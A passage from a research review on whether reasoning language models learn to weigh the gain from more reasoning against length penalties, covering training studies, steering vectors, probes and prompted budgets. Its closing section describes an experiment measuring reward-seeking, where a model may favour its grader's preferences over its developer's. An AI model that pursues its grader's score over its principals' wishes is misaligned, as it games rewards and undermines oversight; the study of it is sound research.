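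An experiment could distinguish the two possibilities by holding a path's activation just below its usual strength, so that more computation no longer completes the plan. An agent that waits for a finished path would keep pacing, while one that accurately estimated the gain from another step would stop pacing and try a push or turn to another box. So far, the agent provides strong evidence that model-free training can produce planning about a puzzle, but no evidence that this agent also plans its own computation.

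## Reasoning language models trained with length penalties

A reasoning language model gains time by writing more tokens, much as the Sokoban agent gains time to plan by making harmless moves. Designers who want shorter reasoning usually take a model that already reasons at length and train it further with a length penalty. This training has to change an existing stopping policy, whereas Graves's networks learned when to stop from scratch.

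### How length enters the reward

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a correct answer a reward of

1 − α × σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation)

Here α sets the strength of the length penalty and σ is the sigmoid function. The mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct responses to the same problem.

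Suppose α is 0.2, and correct responses to a problem average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000. A correct response of 3,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.946, and one of 5,000 tokens earns 0.854. Suppose also that after 3,000 tokens the model has an answer that is 70% likely to be right, and that checking it for another 2,000 tokens would raise this to 80%. The expected reward is 0.7 × 0.946 = 0.66 for stopping and 0.8 × 0.854 = 0.68 for checking, so the model should check. If α is 0.4, the expected rewards are 0.62 for stopping and 0.57 for checking, so it should stop.

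The penalty for an extra token differs between problems. In this example, the first 100 tokens beyond the mean lower the reward by 0.005. If correct responses to an easier problem had a standard deviation of only 100 tokens, the same 100 tokens would lower the reward by 0.046. Arora and Zanette scale the penalty this way so that it does not fall disproportionately on hard problems, which need longer responses. The mean and standard deviation also change as training shortens the responses. To represent this penalty accurately, a model would need to represent the usual length of its own correct responses to similar problems, as well as α.

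With some training algorithms, α can cancel out. GRPO, a common one, subtracts the problem's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the problem's rewards. If every response is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest response scores √3, or about 1.73, regardless of α. Training then pushes toward shorter responses equally hard at α = 0.05 and α = 0.4, so these problems give the network no information about α. Arora and Zanette found that dividing by the standard deviation shortened responses too quickly and sharply lowered accuracy, so they left that step out.

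They also prove that the penalty need not reduce accuracy in an idealized setting where the model can learn any response to any prompt and a correct response always exists. The best model then gives the shortest correct response to every prompt, whatever the value of α, and a lookup table could do the same. The size of the penalty affects the best stopping point only when the model is unsure whether its answer is right, as in the example above.

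### Shorter responses at similar accuracy

Arora and Zanette trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. On the MATH benchmark, a length penalty with α = 0.1 cut the 7-billion-parameter model's responses from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. On harder problems from the 2024 AIME competition, α = 0.2 cut its responses from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered its accuracy by two points.

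The length penalty saved a larger share of tokens on easier problems. Training with α = 0.2 cut token use by 77% on grade-school problems and 22% on AIME, compared with the same training without the penalty. When Arora and Zanette asked for the sum of 1 and 1, the original model wrote more than a page, while a penalized model answered within a few tokens. A model that weighed the gain from more reasoning would show this pattern, but so would one that had learned to skip repeated checks, if it had repeated itself most on easy problems. As with Compute DQN, each value of α required a separately trained model, so the results do not show how one trained model responds to a different penalty.

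Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, returned to the simplest length penalty, which gives a response no reward if it exceeds a fixed limit. They set the limit at 4,000 tokens and changed the training algorithm in three ways:

- They divided by the spread of rewards across the whole batch of problems, because cutting responses off made the spread within one problem unreliable.
- They let training raise the probability of unlikely tokens further in one update. The old restriction had mostly affected words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open new lines of reasoning.
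- They dropped problems on which all 16 sampled responses earned the same reward. At the start of training, all 16 had earned nothing on nearly half the problems, mostly because they were too long.

The table shows the results for the same 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette used.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.2% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
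| AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9% | 84.4% | 7,461 | 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.9% | 5,199 | 2,058 |
| Olympiad Bench | 58.2% | 60.5% | 8,837 | 2,592 |

This reward does not penalize tokens below the limit. Even so, without the third change, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to easy problems dominating training. With the third change, responses shortened at first and then grew again to use more of the limit. A model's responses can therefore be short because of how its training went, even if its reward did not favor shortening them below the limit.

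The model also seems to have kept its responses within the training limit during testing. On AIME, incorrect responses shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131. At about 30 tokens per step, 131 steps is roughly 3,900 tokens, just under the training limit, although the test allowed 32,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues' models, trained under a similar cap, also stopped early.

Some of the shortening may happen without a length penalty. Arora and Zanette's models gave shorter responses on MATH and AIME even with the penalty coefficient α set to 0. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) finds that shorter responses are more often correct early in training, so rewarding correctness alone can favor them. This correlation fades as training continues. The paper also compares three penalty coefficients and finds that larger ones reduce both response length and training accuracy faster.

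### When the answer settles and when the model stops

Jayabahu and Adeleke, whose halt vector appeared earlier, also measured how long the same model keeps reasoning after its answer has settled. The model's probability for the correct answer settled after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the same responses ran to a median of about 3,700, or 2.24 times as long. These figures exclude the 13% of responses that had not settled by the 16,000-token limit.

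This measure can jump too early on easy problems, where the probability often rose before any answer had appeared in the text, perhaps because the model could guess how the answer would begin. It is more trustworthy on AMC competition problems. When Jayabahu and Adeleke made the model answer at the settling point, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 16% without any reasoning.

On the development problems, the extra reasoning changed a correct answer to a wrong one 21.0% of the time and a wrong answer to a correct one 5.1% of the time. Stopping each response at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%. Stopping sooner would therefore have helped even a model that optimized only for accuracy, if it could recognize the right moment.

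Jayabahu and Adeleke then trained the model with a simple length penalty. On AMC problems, average reasoning length fell by only 5.9%, from 6,280 tokens to 5,911, although the median response became 7.7% longer. Accuracy fell by one point. Penalties with a separate budget for each problem shortened reasoning even less. The settling point stayed near 1,650 tokens in every run.

The savings came from the longest responses. In 6.6% of cases, the model settled on the correct answer, then kept reasoning and switched to a wrong one. In this group, the number of tokens written after settling fell from 6,369 to 2,289. But these responses earned no reward because they continued, so the reward for correctness would have discouraged continuing even without a length penalty. The comparison also uses only about 45 responses from each model.

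A typical response still ran far beyond the point where its answer settled, which is evidence that the model was not weighing the length penalty against the gain from more tokens. A model that accurately estimated the gain from those extra tokens would have stopped before generating them under any positive length penalty. This is better evidence than the fact that the settling point did not move. That fact is not by itself evidence against weighing, because a penalty can make a model stop sooner after finding its answer without helping it find the answer faster.

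Jayabahu and Adeleke blame the training signal, because a single reward for a 5,000-token response contains little information about which token should have been the last. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that adding a length penalty hardly changed how often a model returned to an answer it had already given. Editing the training responses reduced these returns, and most of the tokens saved came after the answer had first appeared.

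Neither result holds for length penalties in general. Liu and colleagues started from the same model as Jayabahu and Adeleke and cut the length of AMC responses by 66%. A reduction that large almost certainly shortened typical responses too. Jayabahu and Adeleke acknowledge that well-tuned penalties compress reasoning at least as well as their method. Liu and colleagues did not measure when the answer stopped changing, so we do not know how much of the reduction came from stopping sooner after that point.

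### How the halt vector was built

The halt vector is the difference between the model's average activations before and after its answer settles. Jayabahu and Adeleke calculated it from 457 correct responses to 83 problems, and counted an answer as settled once its probability stayed at 0.9 or above. Both averages come from the same response, so problem difficulty cannot explain the difference.

Another contrast, between correct and incorrect responses, separated the two groups much better. But it did so equally well at the first layer, before the network had computed anything, so it was probably detecting something about the wording of the problems.

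The correlation of −0.82 between steering strength and length came from layer 18 of the model's 28 layers, where steering controlled length best. Steering at 10% of the typical activation size cut the median reasoning length from 4,746 tokens to 3,256, but accuracy fell from 72% to 56%. At 25%, the median was 18 tokens and accuracy was 12%.

If the vector had raised an internal penalty on tokens, the model should have cut its least useful tokens first. More than half the tokens in a typical response came after the answer had settled, so the model could have cut its reasoning by 31% without losing accuracy. The 16-point loss in accuracy suggests that steering ended useful reasoning as readily as useless reasoning. This evidence is not conclusive, because steering may also have impaired the model's mathematical ability, and a model with poor estimates of how much further reasoning helps would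 cut the wrong tokens even if the penalty did rise.

The simpler explanation is that a late-minus-early vector just triggers stopping. Even a model that only counted its tokens and stopped at 4,000 would respond to such a vector, because the vector would point toward higher counts. In a real model, the vector may combine elapsed length with other late features, such as having already written an answer.

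### A control at a different layer

For comparison, Jayabahu and Adeleke rebuilt a direction from *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) that tracks whether a model expects to succeed. Steering along it at layer 6 had almost no effect on length, with a correlation of +0.09. Their summary compares this with the halt vector's −0.82, but the fair comparison is with the halt vector's correlation at the same layer, which was −0.60.

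The halt vector still had much more effect at layer 6, so a push of the same size in another direction was not enough to shorten the reasoning. But layer 6 may be a poor place to test the value axis. In the model Jiang and colleagues studied, the axis changed direction abruptly around layer 13, and its directions before and after that layer were almost unrelated. If something similar happens in Jayabahu and Adeleke's model, steering at layer 6 might have missed the direction that matters in later layers.

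At layer 18, they tested the value axis only as a training target. They trained the model's earlier layers to reproduce the effect of steering once a response had reached the point where the model could answer correctly. Reasoning on AMC became 24% shorter with the halt vector as the target, 2% shorter with the value axis, and 3% longer with a random direction. This supports the claim that the halt vector is special in this model, but does not show how steering along the value axis at layer 18 would affect length.

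### Stopping well without a length penalty

Training the model toward the halt vector took only 24 problems and no length penalty. On five sets of new problems, the trained model used 20% to 24% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 percentage points. Across 100 new problems, the share of reasoning it cut correlated at 0.70 with the share that came after the model could already answer correctly. A uniform cut would have given a correlation of about 0.11. The trained model also reached the 16,000-token limit on 6% to 9% of AIME attempts, down from 31% to 38%.

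The model learned to adapt its stopping to each problem without any penalty on tokens. Jayabahu and Adeleke had found the right stopping points in advance by making the model answer at successive points and checking each answer against the known solution. The network only had to learn to recognize such points. This makes it a good example of an amortized rule, because the difficult comparison was done before training, although its stopping looks like what we would expect from a model that weighs the benefit of continuing against the compute required.

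Making the model's activations point more strongly along the halt vector did not make it stop sooner. The version that moved furthest along the vector wrote 43% more and became much less accurate. Other parts of its activations had also changed, and the later layers apparently depended on those parts staying the same. A high value along the halt vector therefore does not always stop the model, as it should if the vector were an internal compute penalty.

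### What the value axis measures

Jiang and colleagues built the value axis in Qwen3-8B from 300 artificial conversations. In each, a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. After the model has found the rule, its next paragraph begins to satisfy the rule partway through, for example when the dash appears. The axis is the average difference between the activations after that point and those before it. At layers 21 and 22, the axis also separated the text before and after that point for rules not used to build it.

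The axis generalized to mathematics and programming. Activations along it were higher when the model went on to express confidence in its answer to an AIME problem, and they dropped just before the model changed course with a word such as "Wait". They were usually higher for correct code than for the same code with bugs.

Steering toward high value made the model backtrack less on AIME problems and write fewer lines of code and fewer comments on programming problems. Steering toward low value made it backtrack more and write long, rambling comments. So the value axis affects how much this model writes, unlike in Jayabahu and Adeleke's test. The results need not conflict, because the models, layers and tasks differ, and the number of code comments is a different measure from the length of mathematical reasoning.

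A further experiment suggests that the link between value and verbosity is a learned association. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list, which raised the word's position on the value axis. When asked to use the preferred word in naming functions and variables, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Naming a variable after a fruit does not make an explanation less useful or increase the penalty per token, so a model that accurately weighed usefulness against the penalty would not have changed its behavior.

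### Knowing the answer, expecting a gain and representing a price

The value axis tracks expected success, which is different from both the chance that the current answer is right and the gain from more reasoning. The hypothetical cases below show how these three quantities can differ. In each case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for every 1,000 tokens.

| Situation | Chance of being right now | Chance after 1,000 more tokens | Gain | Best choice at a price of 0.05 | Best choice at a price of 0.01 |
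|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled and almost certainly right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | stop | stop |
| Hopeless | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | stop | stop |
| Halfway through a calculation | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | continue | continue |
| Plausible answer, little left to check | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 | stop | continue |

A model that represented only its current chance of being right could not distinguish a hopeless problem from a half-finished calculation. A model that represented only its chance of eventual success could not distinguish the half-finished calculation from the plausible answer, since both end at 0.60. The gain from further reasoning distinguishes all of these cases, but the length penalty matters only for the plausible answer, where the gain is small but positive. Experiments that look for an internal representation of the penalty therefore need cases like that one.

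### Probes for correctness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided models' reasoning into sections that each ended in an intermediate answer, and trained small probes to predict from the models' activations whether that answer was correct. Across six models and four datasets, the probes' AUROC was above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes trained on mathematics transferred poorly to logic puzzles, so they had not learned a fully general signal of correctness.

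Some of the information was available before the model had written the answer. In one model, the probe's highest accuracy was 79%, and its accuracy was only 14 percentage points lower when it was applied to activations from a tenth of the way through a section.

Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model's reasoning once the probe's confidence passed 0.85. This cut token use by about 24% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88.2% instead of 88.6%. They conclude that the model encodes whether its answer is correct but does not fully use this information when deciding whether to continue. However, the model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, without a length penalty, so its training did little to discourage long reasoning. Applying the same probe to a model trained with a penalty would be more informative, because it could show whether the model had become more likely to stop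 when the probe's confidence was high.

A reasoning model's activations may indicate very early whether it will answer correctly. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) used a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations after just four reasoning tokens to predict whether its eventual answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. Part of this performance came from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, since the AUROC fell to 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. David also limited responses to 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which problems the model could finish within that limit. Even when a model's expected success is high after four tokens, it still has to solve the problem, so expected success alone cannot determine when it should stop.

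### Readiness to stop

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) answer yes to the question in their title, *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* Their evidence comes from a search over many possible continuations, which keeps those with the highest average token probability so far and ends when one of them produces the end-of-reasoning marker. On 100 MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 92% accuracy with 2,213 reasoning tokens using this search, compared with 84% and 3,126 tokens using ordinary sampling.

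When the closing marker appeared in these high-probability responses, it tended to rank first among the candidates. Huang and colleagues infer that the model knows when to stop and that ordinary sampling hides this. They used the result to build SAGE, a method that extends responses one whole reasoning step at a time. The result shows that a model can favor ending a direct and confident solution. But the marker may be likely only because the text reads like a finished solution, which could happen even if the model had not estimated the gain from continuing. The search that compares the alternatives is also a program outside the model.

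In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) came closer to training a model to predict the effect of further reasoning. They took 1,000 responses and asked the model for a short answer at up to 40 points in each. An answer counted as stable if every later answer agreed with it. They trained the model to make the closing marker more likely where the answer was stable and less likely before that, while keeping its other predictions close to those of the original model. A stable wrong answer also counted as a reason to stop, which makes sense because the rest of the reasoning did not correct it.

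On MATH problems, this reduced Qwen3-4B's output by 40%, from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, and its accuracy by half a percentage point. Brown and colleagues also adapted the halt vector to this model. It shortened responses by about 14% at almost the same accuracy, so the halt vector works in at least one model other than the one in which Jayabahu and Adeleke found it.

Brown and colleagues tested what the closing marker's probability had come to represent by comparing points where the current answer was correct and the number of tokens so far was the same. Some of these answers stayed correct until the end, and others did not. The marker's probability did not distinguish the two groups in the original model (AUROC 0.50), but partly distinguished them after training (AUROC about 0.70). The trained model's stopping decision therefore contained information about how further reasoning would affect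 the answer, beyond whether the answer was correct at that moment.

This is some of the best evidence that a reasoning model can base its stopping on the effect of continuing. However, the model learned this from labels marking when its answers had become stable, which a length penalty does not provide. Stability is also a coarser measure than the gain from continuing, because the label is the same whether the remaining reasoning would correct a wrong answer or make a correct one wrong and then restore it.

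The training did include something like a price. A weight, w, determines how much the loss rises when the model continues after its answer has become stable, relative to stopping too soon. If the answer is stable with probability q, the loss is lowest when the probability of stopping, p, satisfies

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

With q at 0.8, the best probability of stopping is 0.29 if the weight w is 0.10, and 0.50 if w is 0.25. Changing w only adds a constant to the log-odds of stopping, so the network could store it as a fixed shift in the score for the closing marker, much as a bias could store the compute penalty in ACT. The larger weight produced shorter responses, averaging 2,356 tokens instead of 2,904. But Brown and colleagues trained a separate model for each weight and did not look for the shift. They suggest editing the learned stopping score as future work.

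### Length that depends on cheap cues

Other studies suggest that part of a response's length depends on features that have little to do with the benefit of further reasoning. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaces only the first token of a partial response. The continuation is longer when the new token usually opens long responses, and shorter when it usually opens short ones. The problem and the work done so far stay the same, so an accurate estimate of the benefit of further reasoning should hardly change.

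This fits the earlier finding that a linear model can predict reasoning length before the reasoning starts. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* also reports that its steering vectors for longer reasoning raise the length that the linear model predicts. The same direction in the activations may therefore both predict and set the length. Sensitivity to a single opening word suggests that the length comes from an association with styles of opening, rather than from weighing the benefit of more reasoning against the length penalty in advance.

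Such associations can also make responses too short. *ThinkEdit* (2025) finds that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 occasionally reason very briefly, and that these responses are about 20% less accurate on the hardest MATH problems. The short responses did not necessarily result from an estimate that more reasoning would be useless.

### Before and after penalty training

Comparing a model's activations before and after training would be the most direct way to find out what a length penalty changes. The closest measurement to this is the settling point in Jayabahu and Adeleke's penalty runs, but it depends on when the model can produce the answer and does not show how the model decides to stop.

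*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) compares models across the stages of training that follow pretraining. Probes on the activations at the start of a response improved by less than 5% at nearly every stage, although the accuracy of the written answers rose substantially. Training mainly improved the state the model reached by the end of its reasoning. The study was not about length penalties, but if they work similarly, they may leave the model's initial knowledge of a problem mostly unchanged and alter how it uses the tokens that follow.

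Liu and colleagues trained another model, with 8 billion parameters, under a limit of 6,000 tokens, and its average response fell from 5,996 tokens to 2,735. They then added only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down to 70%, to the original model. Its responses averaged 3,237 tokens, which preserved about 85% of the reduction, and it regained the accuracy on AIME that had been lost in training. A quarter of the changes therefore accounts for most of the shortening, which narrows down where to look for the new stopping behavior, but the experiment does not show what those changes compute.

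*Leash* (2025) adjusts the penalty coefficient during training to reach a target length, and tracks how often words associated with rethinking, summarizing and planning appear as the responses get shorter. Rethinking and summarizing words became much rarer and then leveled off, while planning words kept declining. Training may have taught the model to rethink, summarize and plan less without teaching it to estimate what it would gain from each. A penalty coefficient that keeps changing during training and never appears in the prompt would also be hard for a model to learn as a stable quantity.

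Arora and Zanette's models would allow a better test, because several were trained from the same network with different length-penalty weights (α). Researchers could give these models the same partial responses and measure both the expected gain from continuing and the probability of stopping. If the models store a value for the penalty's strength, those trained at a higher α should stop at larger expected gains, and changing one internal threshold should make one model stop like another. If they have instead learned different habits, such as checking an answer once instead of three times, the differences in stopping should depend on the type of reasoning step, even where the expected gain is the same.

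## Models told their budget or what is rewarded

Most of the experiments so far changed the compute penalty by training a new model. Stating the budget or penalty in the prompt lets researchers change it without retraining. But a language model that stops early when its prompt mentions a penalty may only be following instructions.

### Reasoning for a requested number of tokens

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to write as many tokens as its prompt requests. They added "Think for n tokens" to each math problem, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

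(1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) − 0.0003 × |n − tokens written|

If the prompt requests 2,000 tokens, a correct response of that length earns a reward of 1, and a correct response of either 1,000 or 3,000 tokens earns 0.7. The reward penalizes falling short of the requested length as heavily as exceeding it, so it would not favor a model that had learned to avoid computation.

Aggarwal and Welleck requested lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On math problems, the average length came within about 3% of the request. Responses that were too long and too short partly cancel out in that average, but not in the root-mean-square error, which was 18%. Further training reduced it to 10%.

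The model matched requested lengths less closely on other subjects, with an average error of 21% on tests of general reasoning and 41% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The larger errors came mainly from requests for many tokens on tasks like MMLU, where Aggarwal and Welleck consider long reasoning mostly unnecessary. If the model stopped short because more tokens would gain nothing, this could be a sign that it weighs the benefit of continuing. But the reward never favored stopping short, and a habit learned on math problems could easily work poorly on other questions.

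All four requested lengths lie within the trained range, so the model could be controlling its length well by interpolating between lengths it saw in training. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training another model with the same rewards on longer budgets, using five from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

L1 shows that changing a number in the prompt can control when a model stops, without retraining. To follow that number, the model has to track roughly how much it has written, but it does not have to estimate how much further reasoning would improve its answer.

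### Why obeying a budget is not weighing a price

Consider two problems on which a model's chance of a correct answer grows differently.

| Tokens written | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady problem | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Late-breaking problem | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Given a budget of 3,000 tokens, a model that follows the budget writes 3,000 tokens on both problems. Given a penalty of 0.10 per 1,000 tokens, a model that weighed gain against penalty would also stop at 3,000 on the steady problem, because the next 1,000 tokens gain only 0.08. On the late-breaking problem it would continue to 5,000, because the last 3,000 tokens gain 0.70 and add a penalty of only 0.30.

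A user who sets a budget has to make this comparison for the model, and so needs to know beforehand how hard the problem is. *E1* raises the same objection to token budgets, and trains a model to follow a relative level of effort instead. At the highest level, the number of tokens adapts to the difficulty of the problem. But a relative level, like a budget, doesn't set a penalty per token. If both problems took 5,000 tokens at full effort, a model that wrote half as much at half effort would stop at 2,500 on each, and would lose most of its chance of solving the problem where success comes late.

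Aggarwal and Welleck's second version, L1-Max, comes closer to a price. Its prompt gives a maximum length. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

0.5 + α × (maximum − tokens written), kept between 0 and 1

Suppose α is again 0.0003, and that after 1,000 tokens the model has a 60% chance of being right, which another 500 tokens would raise to 75%. If the maximum is 1,000 tokens, stopping has an expected reward of 0.30 and continuing has 0.26. If the maximum is 2,500, stopping has 0.57 and continuing has 0.60. The stated maximum therefore affects the best stopping point long before the model reaches it.

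L1-Max was as accurate as a comparable model trained without length control, and often used far fewer tokens than the exact-length version, in some cases half as many. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute the saving to shorter responses on easier problems. A model could also save tokens this way by learning a length for each kind of problem and each maximum.

### One budget for a whole exam

A token budget shared between several problems indirectly penalizes token use, because each token used on one problem is unavailable for the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 math questions. The prompt stated one token budget for the whole exam and the points for each question. The models could take the questions in any order and skip or abandon any question.

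The table shows how the number of tokens a model spent on a question correlated with three properties of the question, averaged over the models. For the last row, Fan and colleagues assigned the points at random.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Greater difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| More points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

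The near-zero correlation with points is not decisive, because a question the model has already solved needs no more tokens, however many points it carries. The order of work is stronger evidence, because a model that compared points with tokens would try the valuable questions early, while it still had tokens left. The models mostly followed the printed order, and points had almost no effect on which questions they tried first. In the 20-question exams, the five open models that Fan and colleagues ran themselves did substantial work on only 40% of the questions.

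Fan and colleagues interpret the correlation with difficulty as reactive, meaning that a model keeps going once it has started a hard question. A rule such as "continue until the answer settles" would have this effect without taking the rest of the exam into account. When instructed to plan the budget, models spread their tokens more evenly but did not direct them to the questions worth most.

These models had no special training for exams. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to predict a problem's level of token use before working on it, and to skip problems at the highest level. A second stage of training rewards the model for allocating a shared budget well across a sequence of problems. The predicted level is a learned association, based on how many tokens similar problems took in the past. To use it well, the model might compare it with the remaining budget, or might only have a habit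 of skipping problems that look long.

### Prices stated in the prompt

Few experiments state the size of the penalty in the prompt. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies models that respond to ambiguous questions by guessing what the user means, answering several interpretations at once, or asking a clarifying question. The prompt gives one penalty for asking a clarifying question and another for each word of the final answer, both in points of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. If clarifying would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask when the penalty for asking is 2 but not when it is 20.

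Without training, the models responded poorly to a penalty for asking questions. On one of two datasets, Gemma 2 9B asked more questions as the penalty rose. So did Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked in 24% of cases with no penalty and in 50% with a penalty of 20. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, dropping from 34% to 22%.

Berant and colleagues then sampled many conversations at nine combinations of penalties, calculated which sequence of actions had the highest average reward at each combination, and trained Gemma to imitate it. After training, Gemma asked fewer questions as the penalty for asking rose, including at penalties that had not appeared in training.

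Its individual decisions were less accurate than this average suggests. When raising the penalty for a clarifying question from 0 to 20 changed the best decision about whether to ask, the model made the right change in 45% of cases on one dataset and 62% on the other. The training code had compared gain with penalty, so the model only had to learn what Berant and colleagues call "the association between coefficient values and desired behaviors". At new penalties, it asked about as often as interpolation between the trained ones would predict. An amortized rule that takes the penalty as an input would explain all of these results.

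Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, found much better weighing in a simpler task. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the prompt gives the probability for each box. The model can check a box, which multiplies the eventual reward by a stated factor γ, or commit to one. Ding and colleagues give the best policy as committing once the likeliest box has a probability above γ, and otherwise checking that box. (With three boxes, this rule can check too often. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and γ is 0.6, committing at once earns 0.50 on average, while the best plan that starts with a check earns 0.48.)

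Qwen3-8B, with no training on the task, matched the reference policy in 94% of cases when it had the probabilities and could reason in writing. It matched in 23% without the probabilities, and in 20% with the probabilities but no written reasoning. The model can therefore weigh a gain against a penalty at run time if it has both numbers and can work through them in text. The task penalized only checks, whereas a penalty on reasoning tokens would also apply to the reasoning the model uses to make this comparison.

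The penalty for each action had less influence when the model had to estimate the gain itself. In another task, Qwen3-8B wrote code to read a data file whose format it did not know. It could test one feature of the format or run its code, and each action multiplied the reward by a factor given in the prompt. Ding and colleagues varied these factors widely while training the model by reinforcement learning. The trained model always ran a test before running its code for the first time, whatever the relative penalties.

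According to an earlier section, a penalty that varies and appears in the input would favor a network that uses it. Here the penalty met both conditions, but training still produced a fixed habit. When the prompt also gave estimated probabilities for the possible formats, training produced a model that adapted to the penalty, but its average reward was only slightly higher, at 0.268 compared with 0.259 for the model with the fixed habit.

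A program outside the language model can respond to a compute penalty more dependably. *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) uses learned predictors of value to decide whether to continue a model's reasoning or call a specialist model, and applies a per-token penalty to their estimates. With the same predictors, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.005 cut the average number of calls on grade-school math problems from 6.14 to 2.70, and tokens from 2,586 to 1,314. On harder problems, a middle penalty saved 8% of the tokens without lowering accuracy, and the highest penalty saved another 16% but lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. The program weighs value against compute at run time because its formula includes the penalty, so the result does not show whether a language model would learn to do this from a penalty in training.

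### A price for each reasoning token

None of these experiments told a reasoning model the penalty for each reasoning token and then checked whether it stopped when the gain from more reasoning was less than the penalty. The gate that played Hex and Go in an earlier section received its remaining time, which is a budget rather than a per-token penalty.

The missing experiment would train a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus a penalty per 1,000 tokens. The penalty would vary from problem to problem and appear in the prompt. After training, researchers would interrupt responses at regular intervals and make the model answer, as Jayabahu and Adeleke did, to estimate how its chance of being right grows. They could then compare where the model stops with the best stopping points, using penalties that never appeared in training.

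A model that had only learned to associate high penalties with short responses would also write less on average, so the two problems in the table above would provide a better test than average length. If the model optimizes the penalty, raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 should move the stopping point from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 on the steady problem and leave it at 5,000 on the late-breaking one.

The prompt could also state how much a correct answer is worth. Multiplying both that value and the penalty by ten should not change where the model stops. If the value rises from 1 to 10 while the penalty stays at 0.10, the model should continue to 5,000 tokens on the steady problem, because the last 1,000 tokens now gain 0.20. A model that had only learned to associate "0.10" with short responses would still stop at 3,000.

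### Following an instruction or saving computation

Even a model that passed these tests might stop early only because the prompt asked it to take the price into account. In the box task, Qwen3-8B compared probabilities with prices although Ding and colleagues had not trained it to do so. General skill at arithmetic and following instructions was enough. The model did weigh the two at run time, but that is not evidence that a compute penalty can give a model the aim of saving computation, or that the model would save any if the prompt didn't mention a price.

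The confound can also hide an internal penalty. A model might have learned one from its length penalty but fail to respond to the prompt because it handles stated penalties badly, as the untrained Gemma did.

Researchers could prompt a model with the same stated penalties for length before and after training it with a length penalty that the training prompts don't mention. Only a change in the model's response to the stated penalties could be due to the training penalty. They could also state a penalty for something that training never penalized, such as each equation. If the response to that penalty grew just as much, the model probably became better at following instructions in general.

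Another check is to tell the model that using more tokens carries no penalty. A model that saves tokens only when asked should then reason for as long as reasoning helps. If it still stops early, as Zavidnyi and colleagues' models did when given a larger allowance, training must have changed when it stops, but this could be a habit rather than an aim to save tokens.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

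Researchers can train a belief into a model instead of stating it in the prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) to measure how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. OpenAI's page on the work is titled *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

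The method trains two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers one way of building lists in Python and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other set reverses the two preferences. The documents describe what each party prefers but don't show models complying, because a copy might imitate them. Both copies then write ordinary programs from prompts that mention neither preference. If each copy tends to use the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model favors the grader's preference over leadership's.

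The two parties have to disagree. When Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference in preliminary experiments, models inferred that the others wanted the same. A model trying to please users might then adopt the grader's style because it thinks users want it too.

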